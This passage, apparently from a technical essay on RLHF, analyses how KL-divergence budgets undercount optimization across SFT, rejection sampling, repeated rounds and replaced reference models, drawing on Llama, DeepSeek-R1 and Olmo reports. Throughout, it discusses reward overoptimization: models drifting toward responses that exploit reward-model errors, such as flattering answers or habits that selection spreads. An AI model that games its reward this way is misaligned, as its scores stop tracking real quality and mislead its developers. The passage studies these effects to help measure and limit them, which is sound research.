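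If most of the divergence from SFT reflects style, the correlation may be weak. With a reference divergence of 80 nats, a correlation of 0.1 and a reported divergence of 8 nats, the total is 93 nats, but SFT has raised the RL proxy by only 1.26 standard deviations. Tilting the base model directly by that proxy would produce the same gain with 0.8 nats. RL then adds 4 standard deviations. Reaching the combined gain by direct tilting would take 13.9 nats, so as a measure of optimization, the reported 8 nats is too low and the 93-nat total is far too high.

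To estimate ρ, developers need to compare several responses to the same prompt. If they pool all prompts, two scores can look strongly correlated just because both are higher on easy prompts. The formula also applies to each prompt separately. Suppose SFT moves the model 4 nats on half the prompts and RL moves it 4 nats on the other half. Each stage then averages 2 nats and the average total is 4, but putting the averages into the formula with ρ = 1 would give 8.

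### Where real models depart from these cases

The identity holds for any models whose divergences are finite, but the formulas for the separate cases rely on simplifying assumptions. The assumption that scores are normally distributed is the hardest to check. In the example with a total of 18 nats, the final model's average score is 6 standard deviations above the base model's. If the assumption holds, about one base-model response in a billion would exceed that score. Samples of ordinary size contain no evidence about the shape of the distribution that far out.

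Mroueh notes that reward models usually produce unbounded scores because their last step is a linear layer. He treats tails heavier than normal as a separate case. Heavier tails can make the total divergence larger. If scores follow an exponential distribution, each tilt that doubles the average score has a KL of 0.31 nats. Two such tilts total 1.61 nats, more than the 1.23 given by the normal formula, because the first tilt doubles the spread of the scores as well as their average. Scores with a ceiling behave more like pass/fail scores, and the excess shrinks as responses approach the ceiling.

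An experiment with a fixed pool of samples can miss this growth. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates tilting by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt and computes the KL exactly on that pool. The divergence on such a pool can't exceed log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, even when one response has all the weight. The experiment could therefore measure the predicted total of 4 nats for two stages of 1 nat each, but not the predicted total of 18 nats for stages of 2 and 8 nats.

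SFT data also come from a limited number of samples. Shu and colleagues prove that a model restricted to the stored responses can't make up for good responses missing from the data, and that more training epochs don't help. With a pass rate of p, it takes on the order of 1/p samples per prompt to make success nearly certain and still estimate the tilted distribution well. If no sample passes on a hard prompt, filtering leaves no example for it, and log(1/p) is a poor predictor of how far SFT will move the model on that prompt.

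Zhu, Wang and colleagues state that accumulated tilting also assumes that the reward stays fixed and that every stage reaches its exact optimum. If a developer trains a new reward model between stages, the reward changes, and the formula with ρ is then a better guide than √K₁ + √K₂. Ordinary training does not reach the exact optimum. Zhu, Wang and colleagues add that if the reference is a moving average of model weights, the tilts no longer multiply exactly and typically accumulate more slowly.

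The strength of selection may not stay constant either. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyzes GRPO with pass/fail rewards, where each ideal update depends on the reference model, the previous model and the previous model's pass rate. Under mild assumptions, the pass rate settles at a fixed point above the reference model's, so repeated updates don't each add the same amount of tilt.

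The ceiling of log(1/p) for pass/fail scores holds even if the strength varies, but only if training treats all passing responses alike. A model that learns to prefer one correct answer can exceed this ceiling, as in the earlier example with two correct answers.

Even when the formula predicts the proxy score correctly, it may not predict quality. *Gradient Regularization* compared training that periodically replaced the reference model with training that kept the original reference and used a lower β. Both methods have the same ideal final distribution and reached matching proxy rewards in the experiments, but true reward was significantly higher with the replaced references. The paper looks for the explanation in the optimization process, which the ideal formulas leave out.

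## Repeated rounds and replaced reference models in practice

Developers of large models usually go through several rounds of selecting samples, fine-tuning on them and optimizing the fine-tuned model before release. Their reports describe the selection in some detail but often leave unclear which reference model the KL penalty uses. Some recent pipelines have no KL penalty.

### Llama 2

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat models after SFT, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Through V4, the team used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They drew K responses to each prompt from the latest model, kept the one with the highest reward-model score and fine-tuned on those responses. They then ran proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, starting from the rejection-sampling checkpoint. By that point, they had used reward-model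 scores to select training data for four successive versions.

The PPO objective penalizes divergence from π_0. Touvron and colleagues call π_0 the original policy but don't say which checkpoint it was. Just before this, they name the pretrained language model as the policy to optimize, although PPO started from a rejection-sampling checkpoint.

The choice of π_0 could greatly change how much optimization goes uncounted. If K was 10 and each version copied its winners exactly, V4 would produce the same responses as best-of-10,000 sampling from the SFT model, and its divergence from the SFT model would be 8.2 nats. In that case, if π_0 was the V4 checkpoint, the reported divergence would leave out as much as 9.2 nats of this selection. If π_0 was the SFT model, the reported divergence would include the selection but not SFT, and if π_0 was the pretrained model, it would leave nothing out.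 RL code normally uses the starting checkpoint as the reference, so π_0 was most likely the V4 checkpoint.

The penalty was also weak. The team rescaled reward scores to a standard deviation of about 1 and set β to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. If scores are normally distributed, the optimum at β = 0.01 is 5,000 nats from the reference, which no real run would approach. The team trained for 200 to 400 iterations and stopped early based on held-out prompts, which probably limited how far the model moved more than the penalty did.

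Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples for selection. The smaller models trained on the selected samples, so their data reflected every other difference between them and the large model as well as the effect of selection, and no formula based on K gives their divergence.

### Llama 3 and six rounds of selection

Meta repeated the cycle more often for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO, which the team chose because more complex RL algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. In each round, the team sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt from the latest model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. It also used reward-model scores to filter the data for quality.

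The early rounds' data contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologetic responses, so the team wrote rules to remove or rebalance these examples. Repeated selection can spread a habit quickly if the reward model scores it highly. If 2% of responses have a habit and the reward model always ranks them highest, one round of best-of-10 raises their share to 18% and a second raises it to 87%. But the habits could also have come from human-written or synthetic examples, so their presence does not prove that selection caused them.

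An idealized case shows how much divergence six rounds could produce. Suppose the same scorer picks the best of 10 responses in every round, and each new model copies the winners exactly. The sample counts multiply across rounds, so six rounds are equivalent to picking the best of 1,000,000 responses from the original model. The last column of the table tracks a set of faulty responses that always score highest and have an initial probability of one in a million.

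| Rounds of best-of-10 | Equivalent n | KL from starting model, in nats | Sum of the rounds' KLs | Share of faulty responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 100 | 3.62 | 2.81 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.21 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.61 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10.5 | 7.01 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 8.42 | 63% |

A developer who measured each model against the previous one would see 1.40 nats every time. These figures add up to 8.4 nats, but the actual divergence is 12.8. With 30 samples per prompt, the sum is 14.6 nats and the actual divergence 19.4. The faulty responses are also hard to notice early, because a check of 100 responses after the third round would probably find none.

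The real figure for Llama 3 is unknown, and several features of the pipeline would move it away from 12.8 nats:

- **Changing reward models.** If each round used a scorer unrelated to the others, the total would be exactly the 8.4-nat sum. Scorers that partly agree allow a higher total, but there is a firm limit. Each exact best-of-10 round makes a response at most 10 times likelier, so the first five rounds can contribute no more than 5 × log 10 nats. Adding 1.4 nats for the last round gives a limit of 12.9 nats for any sequence of scorers.
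- **Imperfect copying.** If each model learned only half of the change in log odds, six rounds would equal best-of-27,700, or 9.2 nats. Training that overshoots could take the total above the limit for exact selection.
- **Mixed data.** A final dataset with equal shares of winners from all six rounds would be between 5.3 and 7.1 nats from the starting model. Human-written and synthetic examples would change the figure again.
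- **Quality filters.** A filter that kept a quarter of the winners would move the pool 1.4 nats from the unfiltered winners, partly by changing the mix of prompts.
- **DPO between rounds.** DPO moves each model away from its SFT checkpoint before the next round of sampling. The best-of-n formula includes none of that movement.

### Restarting from base weights

Some developers fine-tune the original base model on samples from a later, heavily optimized model. DeepSeek's reasoning models provide unusually clear evidence that this doesn't restart the count of optimization, even though the new model starts from unoptimized weights.

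DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with automatic checks for correct answers and the required format. As Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1*, the team then built R1 in four steps:

1. They collected thousands of R1-Zero solutions, kept those that were correct and readable, rewrote them in a more natural style and fine-tuned the base model on the result.
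2. They trained this model with RL.
3. They sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt from the RL-trained checkpoint and kept only correct ones, which gave about 600,000 examples. They added about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, then fine-tuned the base model again.
4. They ran a second stage of RL on the new model.

The intermediate models' scores show where the improvement happened. AIME is a high-school mathematics competition, and ArenaHard uses GPT-4 to compare answers to user requests.

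| Model | Last training step | AIME 2024, % | ArenaHard, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining | 15.6 | – |
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 77.9 | 53.6 |
| R1-Dev1 | SFT on rewritten R1-Zero solutions | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| R1-Dev2 | First RL stage | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| R1-Dev3 | SFT of base weights on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Second RL stage | 79.8 | 92.3 |

R1-Dev3 reached 78.1% on AIME through SFT alone, and the second RL stage added only 1.7 points. If that stage measured KL from R1-Dev3, its KL excluded the training that produced nearly all of the improvement on AIME. By the data processing inequality, raising the pass rate from 15.6% to 78.1% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.96 nats, and raising it from 78.1% to 79.8% requires at least 0.001 nats. The true divergences are probably much larger, because a change in pass rate reflects only a small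 part of what changes in a long solution.

By contrast, R1-Dev3 scored slightly below R1-Dev1 on ArenaHard, a user-preference benchmark. Most of R1's later gain on that benchmark came from the second RL stage, which introduced reward models for helpfulness and safety. Guo and colleagues attribute the small gain in mathematics to the extensive RL on reasoning in earlier stages. The uncounted share of optimization can therefore differ widely between tasks within one model.

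The optimization persists after the restart because the kept samples reflect how RL changed the checkpoint as well as the filter's effect. DeepSeek also fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples without doing any RL itself, and they outperformed the instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

Some web pages in DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that even the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

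A restart can still undo part of the drift. DeepSeek removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, so the new model had fewer examples of these habits to copy. If RL changed behavior only on prompts outside the dataset, those changes may also disappear.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a similar process for Tencent's model for robots and other physical agents. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model, trained it with RL, then sampled four responses per query from the resulting model. Each response had to meet a threshold on the same reward used in RL, and another language model checked the quality of its reasoning. This left about a million examples. The team fine-tuned the original pretrained model on these examples, along with data that gave answers without reasoning. It then trained two copies with RL on different kinds of reward and merged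 their weights.

The Tencent team restarted to avoid the narrow range of responses the model had at the end of RL. This may help, but the filter favored queries on which the four sampled answers agreed. These would tend to be easy queries, where filtering for correctness changes the responses less. Queries on which the answers differ often have several plausible answers, so the filter might also remove some of the variety that the restart was meant to recover.

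### Where the pipelines count from

The table lists the selection that came before each pipeline's later optimization and the model from which that optimization counts KL.

| Pipeline | Earlier selection or RL | KL coefficient | KL counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, PPO | Reward-model winners through V4 | 0.01 or 0.005 | Probably the rejection-sampling checkpoint |
| Llama 3, DPO | Reward-model winners in each round | No separate RL penalty | Normally that round's SFT model |
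| R1-Zero | None after pretraining | 0.001 | The latest model, replaced every 400 steps |
| R1, first RL stage | Correct R1-Zero solutions | 0.001 | The latest model, replaced every 400 steps |
| Hy-Embodied, both RL stages | SFT, then filtered samples from the first RL stage | None | – |

As in the GLM-4.5 and Olmo runs mentioned earlier, the RL loss given in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* has no KL term. It clips the ratio between each token's new and old probability to a range of 0.8 to 1.35. But the old probability comes from the model that generated the current batch, so clipping restrains each update without limiting how far the model can move over a whole run.

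R1-Zero's penalty was also too small to restrain it much. The mathematics examples in R1's SFT data average about 6,100 tokens. If a response of that length differed from the reference by 0.01 nats per token, the total difference would be 61 nats. At a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty would be about 0.06, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

### What happens when the reference moves

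R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and used 26 successive references, one for every 400 steps. Guo and colleagues replaced the references because a model can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and they wanted to balance freedom to explore against stable training. Each replacement resets the divergence from the reference to zero, so the penalty limits how fast the model moves but not its total distance from the base model.

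The word "wait", often a sign that the model is reconsidering a step, was nearly absent early in R1-Zero's training. It appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000 and became much more common after step 8,000. Suppose its probability at some point in a solution rose tenfold before the reference model was last replaced and tenfold again afterward. Each use there would add 2.3 nats to the log ratio against the current reference and 4.6 nats against the base model.

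In the ideal case that Zhu and colleagues called accumulated tilting in March 2026, replacing the reference K times has the same effect as dividing β by K. As K grows, probability concentrates on the responses with the highest reward, including any that score well because of a flaw. With normally distributed scores, 26 stages that each move 0.1 nats from their own reference would end 67.6 nats from the starting model, although the 26 separate distances sum to only 2.6 nats.

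This ideal case describes R1-Zero poorly. With β = 0.001, the optimum of the first stage would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, leaving later stages nothing to add. R1-Zero's accuracy instead rose over thousands of steps, so training was far from the optimum when the references changed. Accumulated tilting matters more when β is large enough to constrain the model and each stage runs long enough to reach its optimum.

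Experiments by Zhu and colleagues support the warning. They rewarded an image generator for rendering requested text. Updating the reference quickly made training converge faster, but the divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable, and the generator ended up producing plain text on flat backgrounds. Updating the reference more slowly avoided this collapse.

They also compared their method with DiffusionNFT, an earlier method that uses a moving reference. DiffusionNFT raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.97, but ImageReward, a learned measure of human preference that training did not target, fell from 0.87 to −0.81. The new method, which adds a second KL penalty always measured from the pretrained model, reached a text accuracy of 0.92 and kept ImageReward at 0.87. The two methods differ in other ways too, so this comparison alone can't show that the fixed penalty caused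 the improvement. Stronger evidence comes from another task, where Zhu and colleagues added their version of the penalty to DiffusionNFT and it preserved image quality while rewards stayed high.

These reports include no equivalent test of language models. Replaced references did better in the comparison in *Gradient Regularization*, but that comparison matched the total strength of the two methods. A developer who replaces the reference and leaves β unchanged increases that strength. Adding a second penalty, measured from the fixed base model, would limit the total strength while the nearby reference keeps training stable.

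### Whether fresh labels limit the harm

Accumulated tilting assumes a fixed reward, but Llama 2's reward changed as Meta retrained its reward models on new human comparisons. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. Touvron and colleagues considered it important to gather comparisons of the latest model's responses before each new round, to keep the reward models accurate on its outputs.

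New labels could stop the accumulation across rounds. When one round's model exploits an error in the reward model, human raters see the resulting responses and may mark them down. If they do, the next reward model learns not to favor such responses, while responses of real quality keep earning high scores in every round.

A simple example shows how much this could help. Suppose each reward score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance. Developers tilt the model six times, by 1 nat each time. True quality rises by 6 standard deviations in every row below, but the divergence depends on whether the errors persist.

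| Errors in successive reward models | KL due to quality, in nats | KL due to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same in all six | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Half the variance persists | 18 | 10.5 | 28.5 |
| Independent each time | 18 | 3 | 21 |

Retraining removes most of the wasted movement only if the errors change. New labels can't correct a bias that the raters share. Meta also kept older and open-source comparisons in its training data, which could preserve some errors from round to round.

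Touvron and colleagues checked for overoptimization with a second, more general reward model trained on open-source comparisons. They saw no divergence between their reward and human preferences, and hypothesized that the repeated updates might be helping to prevent it. They did not report a comparison with a run that kept the old reward model, so the hypothesis remains untested. The second reward model was also a limited check, because Meta's own reward models were trained partly on open-source comparisons too. GPT-4 still preferred the final model to ChatGPT in more than 60% of comparisons, a smaller margin than Meta's reward models gave.

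The same project's models improved continuously overall, but RLHF-V3, trained only on samples from the previous version, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Fresh labels had not prevented this regression. The team noticed it by reading the outputs and fixed it by adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data.

When Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained against a learned helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising during a single run while performance on competitive programming problems fell. They responded by using preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage. For reasoning tasks, they avoided learned reward models altogether, partly because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the pipeline.

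Automatic checks are harder to exploit than a learned reward, but they usually stay the same from stage to stage. Human labels collected between rounds won't correct a faulty check unless someone uses them to rewrite it. Tencent used the same family of reward functions in the first RL stage, to filter the SFT data, and in the second RL stage, so a flaw in one of them could have favored the same wrong responses all three times.

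## Measuring how far a reference model is from its base model

The formulas for best-of-n sampling, filters and repeated rounds describe ideal cases that real training doesn't match. Anyone with the weights of both the base model and the reference model can estimate their divergence directly. Interpreting the estimate is harder, because the divergence reflects both selection for the proxy and changes in format, style and length.

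### The direct estimate

Engineers can estimate the reference divergence the same way as the reported one, by averaging a log ratio over sampled responses. For each divergence, the table shows which model to sample from and which log ratio to average.

| Responses come from | Average of | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | log π_ref − log π_base | Reference divergence |
| Final model | log π − log π_ref | Reported divergence |
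| Final model | log π − log π_base | Total divergence |
| Final model | log π_ref − log π_base | Uncounted divergence |

The models must sample at a temperature of 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens, because any other setting draws responses from a different distribution.

The number of responses needed depends on how much the log ratio varies between them. If its standard deviation is 20 nats, 256 responses give a standard error of 1.25 nats. That is precise enough to measure a divergence of 80 nats but too coarse to reliably detect the 1.84 nats of best-of-16 selection.

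### Choosing an estimator

A KL divergence can't be negative, but the log ratio for a single response can, so a small sample may give an impossible negative estimate. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared this plain average, k1, with two alternatives. With r = π_base(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) for a response from the reference model, they are

k1 = −log r,  k2 = (log r)²/2,  k3 = r − 1 − log r

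k2 and k3 are never negative. The averages of k1 and k3 equal the true KL, while k2's average is close to it only when the KL is small. Schulman tested all three on pairs of normal distributions with equal spread, at true KLs of 0.005 and 0.5 nats, and k3 appeared to be the best choice. Extending his example to larger KLs reverses that result. The table gives the standard deviation of each estimator on a single sample, as a multiple of the true KL.

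| True KL, in nats | k1 spread | k3 spread | k2 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 1.4 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 100% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 373 | 400% |

In this example, k3 becomes noisier than k1 when the divergence exceeds about 0.63 nats. RL code often applies k3 to single tokens, where divergences are usually far smaller, but the divergence over a whole response can easily exceed that level.

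Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found the same problem in a real model. They took a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews, trained it with DPO to write positive ones, and sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The KL between the two models was 6.76 nats per response. With one response per prompt, estimates from the plain average had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats. Estimates from k3 had a standard deviation of 2.54 nats and averaged only 6.28. Rare negative reviews that had been likely before DPO caused this problem, because they make r very large.

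Amini and colleagues recommend a third approach, which uses each model's full set of next-token probabilities. The KL over whole responses breaks down into next-token KLs, so an engineer can compute the exact KL at every position in a sampled response and add up the results. This estimate is never negative, and its standard deviation in the film-review test was 0.11 nats. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes the same calculation for KL from an SFT model, with one response to each of 256 prompts.

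The uncounted divergence isn't a KL divergence and can be negative. The plain average is the right choice for estimating it, because k2 and k3 never give negative values. A less noisy version averages the log ratio of π_ref to π_base over every possible next token, weighted by the final model's probability for that token.

### Units, direction and prompts

Published figures often measure something other than KL per response. Suppose a 10-token response has a log ratio of 5 nats and a 990-token response has one of 9.9 nats. The average is 7.45 nats per response. Dividing total nats by total tokens gives 0.015 nats per token, but averaging the two responses' per-token figures gives 0.255. Only the per-response figure is on the same scale as log n − (n − 1)/n.

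*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compares only the first token each model predicts. This measurement leaves out the rest of the response, where most of the divergence may lie.

KL divergence also depends on the order of the two models. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) reports KL(π_base‖π_trained) averaged over tokens, which penalizes a trained model for losing responses that the base model gave. For best-of-n, this reversed divergence is n − 1 − log n, which is 12.2 nats for best-of-16, compared with 1.84 nats for the usual KL(π_trained‖π_base). For an exact pass/fail filter, the reversed divergence is infinite.

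A divergence figure also applies only to the prompts it was measured on. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) measured Qwen3-4B-Instruct after GRPO training on Countdown, an arithmetic task. The KL from the starting model was 0.376 on Countdown prompts and 0.049 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Divergence can also grow on prompts that the model is no longer trained on. With another training method, evolution strategies, the KL on Countdown prompts rose from 0.206 to 0.551 as the model was trained on three other tasks.

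### What format and prompting add

Fine-tuned models use a chat template, which puts fixed markers around each message, while base models usually continue plain text. This difference can greatly affect the total and uncounted divergences, but not the reported divergence, because the final and reference models normally share a template.

Suppose the base model gives the marker that ends a response a probability of one in a million. For a reference model that reliably produces the marker, that token alone adds 13.8 nats to the distance from the base model, more than the 12.8 nats of six ideal rounds of best-of-10. Excluding the marker removes those nats, but ending a response properly can be part of the score. In the OLMo 2 training runs described in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a response earns no reward unless it ends with the end-of-text token.

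The measured distance also depends on the base model's prompt. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compares Mistral-7B with the same model given example conversations in its prompt. On 25 question-and-answer pairs, the next-token probabilities differed substantially only over the first few tokens. The weights were identical, so training did not cause this difference. Fine-tuning on as few as three examples produced a larger average gap, which did not disappear later in the response.

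A base model prompted with examples is therefore a better starting point for measuring what training added beyond a change of format. The measured divergence then depends on the choice of examples, so developers should publish both the prompt and the divergence from the unprompted model. Another control, which takes more compute, is to fine-tune a copy of the base model on unselected responses in the same format and measure the reference model's divergence from that copy.

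Longer responses also accumulate more nats, which complicates comparisons between models. To compare diversity across OLMo 2's training stages, *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) cuts every stage's responses to a prompt to the same number of bytes. Engineers can similarly measure KL over a fixed number of tokens, such as the first 100. By the data processing inequality, the result can't exceed the KL for complete responses, but it leaves out any change in length that raters or a reward model favor.

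### Which checkpoint is the base?

Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and that midtraining data often include text formatted as instructions and answers. A checkpoint developers call "base" may therefore have already trained on the kind of examples SFT uses.

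*Olmo 3* (2025) documents a clear case. After pretraining, the base model trained on a 100-billion-token mix that included these sources:

| Source in the midtraining mix | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT data | 1.1% |
| Flan, a collection of instruction tasks | 5.0% |
| Synthetic reasoning traces | 8.3% |

The Olmo team included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining to prepare the model for later training. They also ran SFT on models trained with candidate mixes and evaluated the results, so performance after fine-tuning helped shape the base model. Their version of the Tülu 3 data replaced chat markers with blank lines and restored some examples that the original Tülu 3 team had filtered out, so it reflected only part of that team's selection.

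Other developers have gone further. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) reports that synthetic data make up about 80% of midtraining tokens, and that reasoning trajectories are the largest category. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a midtraining budget of about 40% reasoning, 30% coding and agents, and 30% general chat.

Midtraining on such data probably brings the base model closer to the later SFT model. A small reference divergence may then mean that the developers moved some of the optimization to an earlier stage. Measuring from the checkpoint before midtraining would include that optimization, along with everything else the model learned from the 100 billion midtraining tokens. Selection also affects that earlier checkpoint, because the Olmo team took the web pages that a quality classifier rated highest and repeated them up to seven times in the pretraining data.

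Some papers define their starting point explicitly. In *PriFT* (2026), Wang, Salzmann and colleagues use "pretrained model" for the checkpoint before SFT, whether or not it comes straight from pretraining. They also show that a little fine-tuning can matter. Their method uses a frozen model's probabilities to weight each SFT token, and it worked noticeably worse when that model had already been trained on just 2,000 examples with an objective that favored tokens it already found likely. Performance dropped less when that earlier training was ordinary SFT.

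### What researchers have measured

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that KL from the starting model predicts how much a model forgets. Its strongest result comes from a small image classifier trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned only to tell odd digits from even ones. A quadratic curve in KL(π_start‖π_tuned) predicted how much accuracy the classifier lost on clothing with an R² of 0.96. The usual direction of KL, with samples from the tuned model, gave 0.93, while measures of weight change gave 0.34 to 0.58.

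The fit was weaker for language models, at R² = 0.71. Those experiments started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, and trained it on mathematics, science questions or tool use. The KL figures therefore leave out the earlier tuning, just as a KL budget measured from an SFT model leaves out the fine-tuning that produced it.

On the science questions, SFT moved the model much farther from its base, measured by KL, than two on-policy methods that reached the same accuracy. On-policy methods train the model on its own current responses. Shenfeld and colleagues tested GRPO and a simpler method that repeatedly samples from the model and trains only on correct answers. They built the SFT set from correct GPT-4o answers.

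The source of the answers explains much of this difference. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the model's own samples that pass the check gives the distribution closest to the model in KL, among all distributions that always pass. Correct answers from GPT-4o also pass but may be very unlikely under the model. In the digit task, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when its labels came from the always-correct distribution closest to the original model. SFT doesn't always move a model far, so a developer needs to know where the examples came from.

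In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) report a risk for developers who sample only once. They trained Llama and Qwen instruct models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on correct answers that each model had written before training. This caused more forgetting than GRPO did for similar gains on the target task. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch substantially reduced the forgetting. They measured forgetting by accuracy on other tasks, not by divergence, but their result fits the earlier point that a model trained on filtered samples can end up farther from its base model than the samples themselves are.

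In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Meng, Huang and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team looked at where in a response the changes occur. They sampled 32 answers to each AIME problem from tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the tuned and base models' next-token distributions at every position. This divergence is a symmetric relative of KL that can't exceed 0.69 nats. On AIME 2024, it was close to zero at more than 83% of positions after DAPO, an RL method without a KL penalty, and at more than 98% after SimpleRL, a more constrained method.

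Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model for five epochs on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This SFT produced many more positions with high divergence, spread over the whole response. In a separate comparison with equal dataset sizes and numbers of steps, they measured the total change in the weights relative to the weights' size.

| Model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
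| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.00143 | 0.00347 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.00136 | 0.00944 |

The SFT examples came from another model, as in *RL's Razor*, so the token comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Adding up the Jensen–Shannon divergences across tokens also wouldn't give the KL for a response, because the divergence at each token has an upper limit.

Another experiment by Meng and colleagues shows that a few tokens can account for most of a gain in performance. They let the base model write answers but took the next token from the DAPO model wherever the two diverged strongly. Changing about 8% of the tokens raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to more than 44%, roughly the DAPO model's level. The number of nats in a response is therefore a poor guide to how much training has improved its score.

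Nobody appears to have published per-response KL figures for the successive stages of Tülu 3 or Olmo 3, but public checkpoints make it possible to measure them. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists models from each stage of OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. For OLMo 2, an engineer could sample responses from the final model and score them under the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints.

Olmo 3 would also allow a comparison with RL-Zero, a version trained with RL directly from the base model. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), SFT for the Olmo 3 Instruct model starts from the SFT checkpoint of the separate Think model, so measuring from the start of Instruct's own SFT would mistakenly leave out the first round of SFT.

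### Isolating movement toward the proxy

One way to separate movement toward the proxy from other changes is to sample many answers to the same prompts from the base and reference models, score them with the proxy, and estimate the KL between the two score distributions. A score depends only on the prompt and response, so by the data processing inequality this KL is a lower bound on the KL between the models' response distributions. The two KLs are equal if the reference model is an exact tilt of the base model by that score.

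Suppose both models' scores are normally distributed. Measured in units of the base model's standard deviation, the reference model's average is higher by Δ and its standard deviation is s. The KL between the score distributions is

log(1/s) + (s² + Δ²)/2 − 1/2

If Δ is 1.5 and s is 0.8, this comes to 1.17 nats.

This method misses any change between responses with equal scores. If SFT replaces careful answers with flattering ones that the reward model scores the same, the score distribution does not change. The method also counts movement toward lower scores, because a fall in the average score adds as many nats as an equal rise. Large divergences are also hard to estimate. With 1,000 base-model answers per prompt, we cannot tell how rare a score is if it exceeds all of them. Grouping scores into broad bands makes the estimate more stable but can only lower the true value of the bound.

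The second method needs only a win rate. If w is the probability that the proxy prefers a reference-model response to a base-model response, with ties counting as half, the equivalent n is

n = w/(1 − w)

This inverts the n/(n + 1) win rate of best-of-n sampling with continuous scores. The best-of-n formula then converts n into nats.

| Win rate over base model | Equivalent n | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
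| 60% | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.31 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.00 |
| 99% | 99 | 3.61 |

The win rate equals the average percentile of the reference model's responses among the base model's. The earlier comparison with exponential tilting showed that best-of-n reaches a given average percentile with almost the least possible KL. For win rates above 50%, the KL in the last column exceeds that minimum by at most about 0.03 nats. Equivalent n therefore gives an approximate lower bound on the full divergence, whatever method produced the reference model.

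In the example with normal scores, the win rate is 88%, which gives an equivalent n of 7.3 and a KL of 1.12 nats, close to the 1.17 from the score distributions. The two methods give different results if SFT makes scores more uniform without raising them. If the average stays the same and the standard deviation falls to 0.3, the score distributions differ by 0.75 nats, but the win rate is 50% and the equivalent n is 1. Equivalent n doesn't measure this narrowing or how much better a winning response scores.

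The estimate is imprecise when the win rate is very high. With 1,000 independent comparisons, a measured win rate of 95% is consistent with about 1.8 to 2.3 nats, and a win rate of 99% is consistent with about 3.1 to 4.6. Ties cause a different error. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, the win rate can't exceed 75%, so the equivalent n can't exceed 3. For a model that always gives the better answer, the method gives 0.43 nats instead of the true 0.69.

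Averaging win rates over prompts can also hide strong selection. If the reference model wins 99% of comparisons on half the prompts and 51% on the rest, the overall win rate of 75% converts to 0.43 nats. Converting each half's win rate separately and then averaging gives 1.80 nats.

Neither method shows why the reference model scores higher. Expert demonstrations can raise the proxy score even if no one used that score to select them. Format can also raise it, because a base model that responds to a question with more questions will lose nearly every comparison. Giving the base model a few example answers in its prompt makes the comparison fairer, so any remaining advantage is more likely to reflect the content and style of the answers.

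## Consequences for overoptimization and for safe KL budgets

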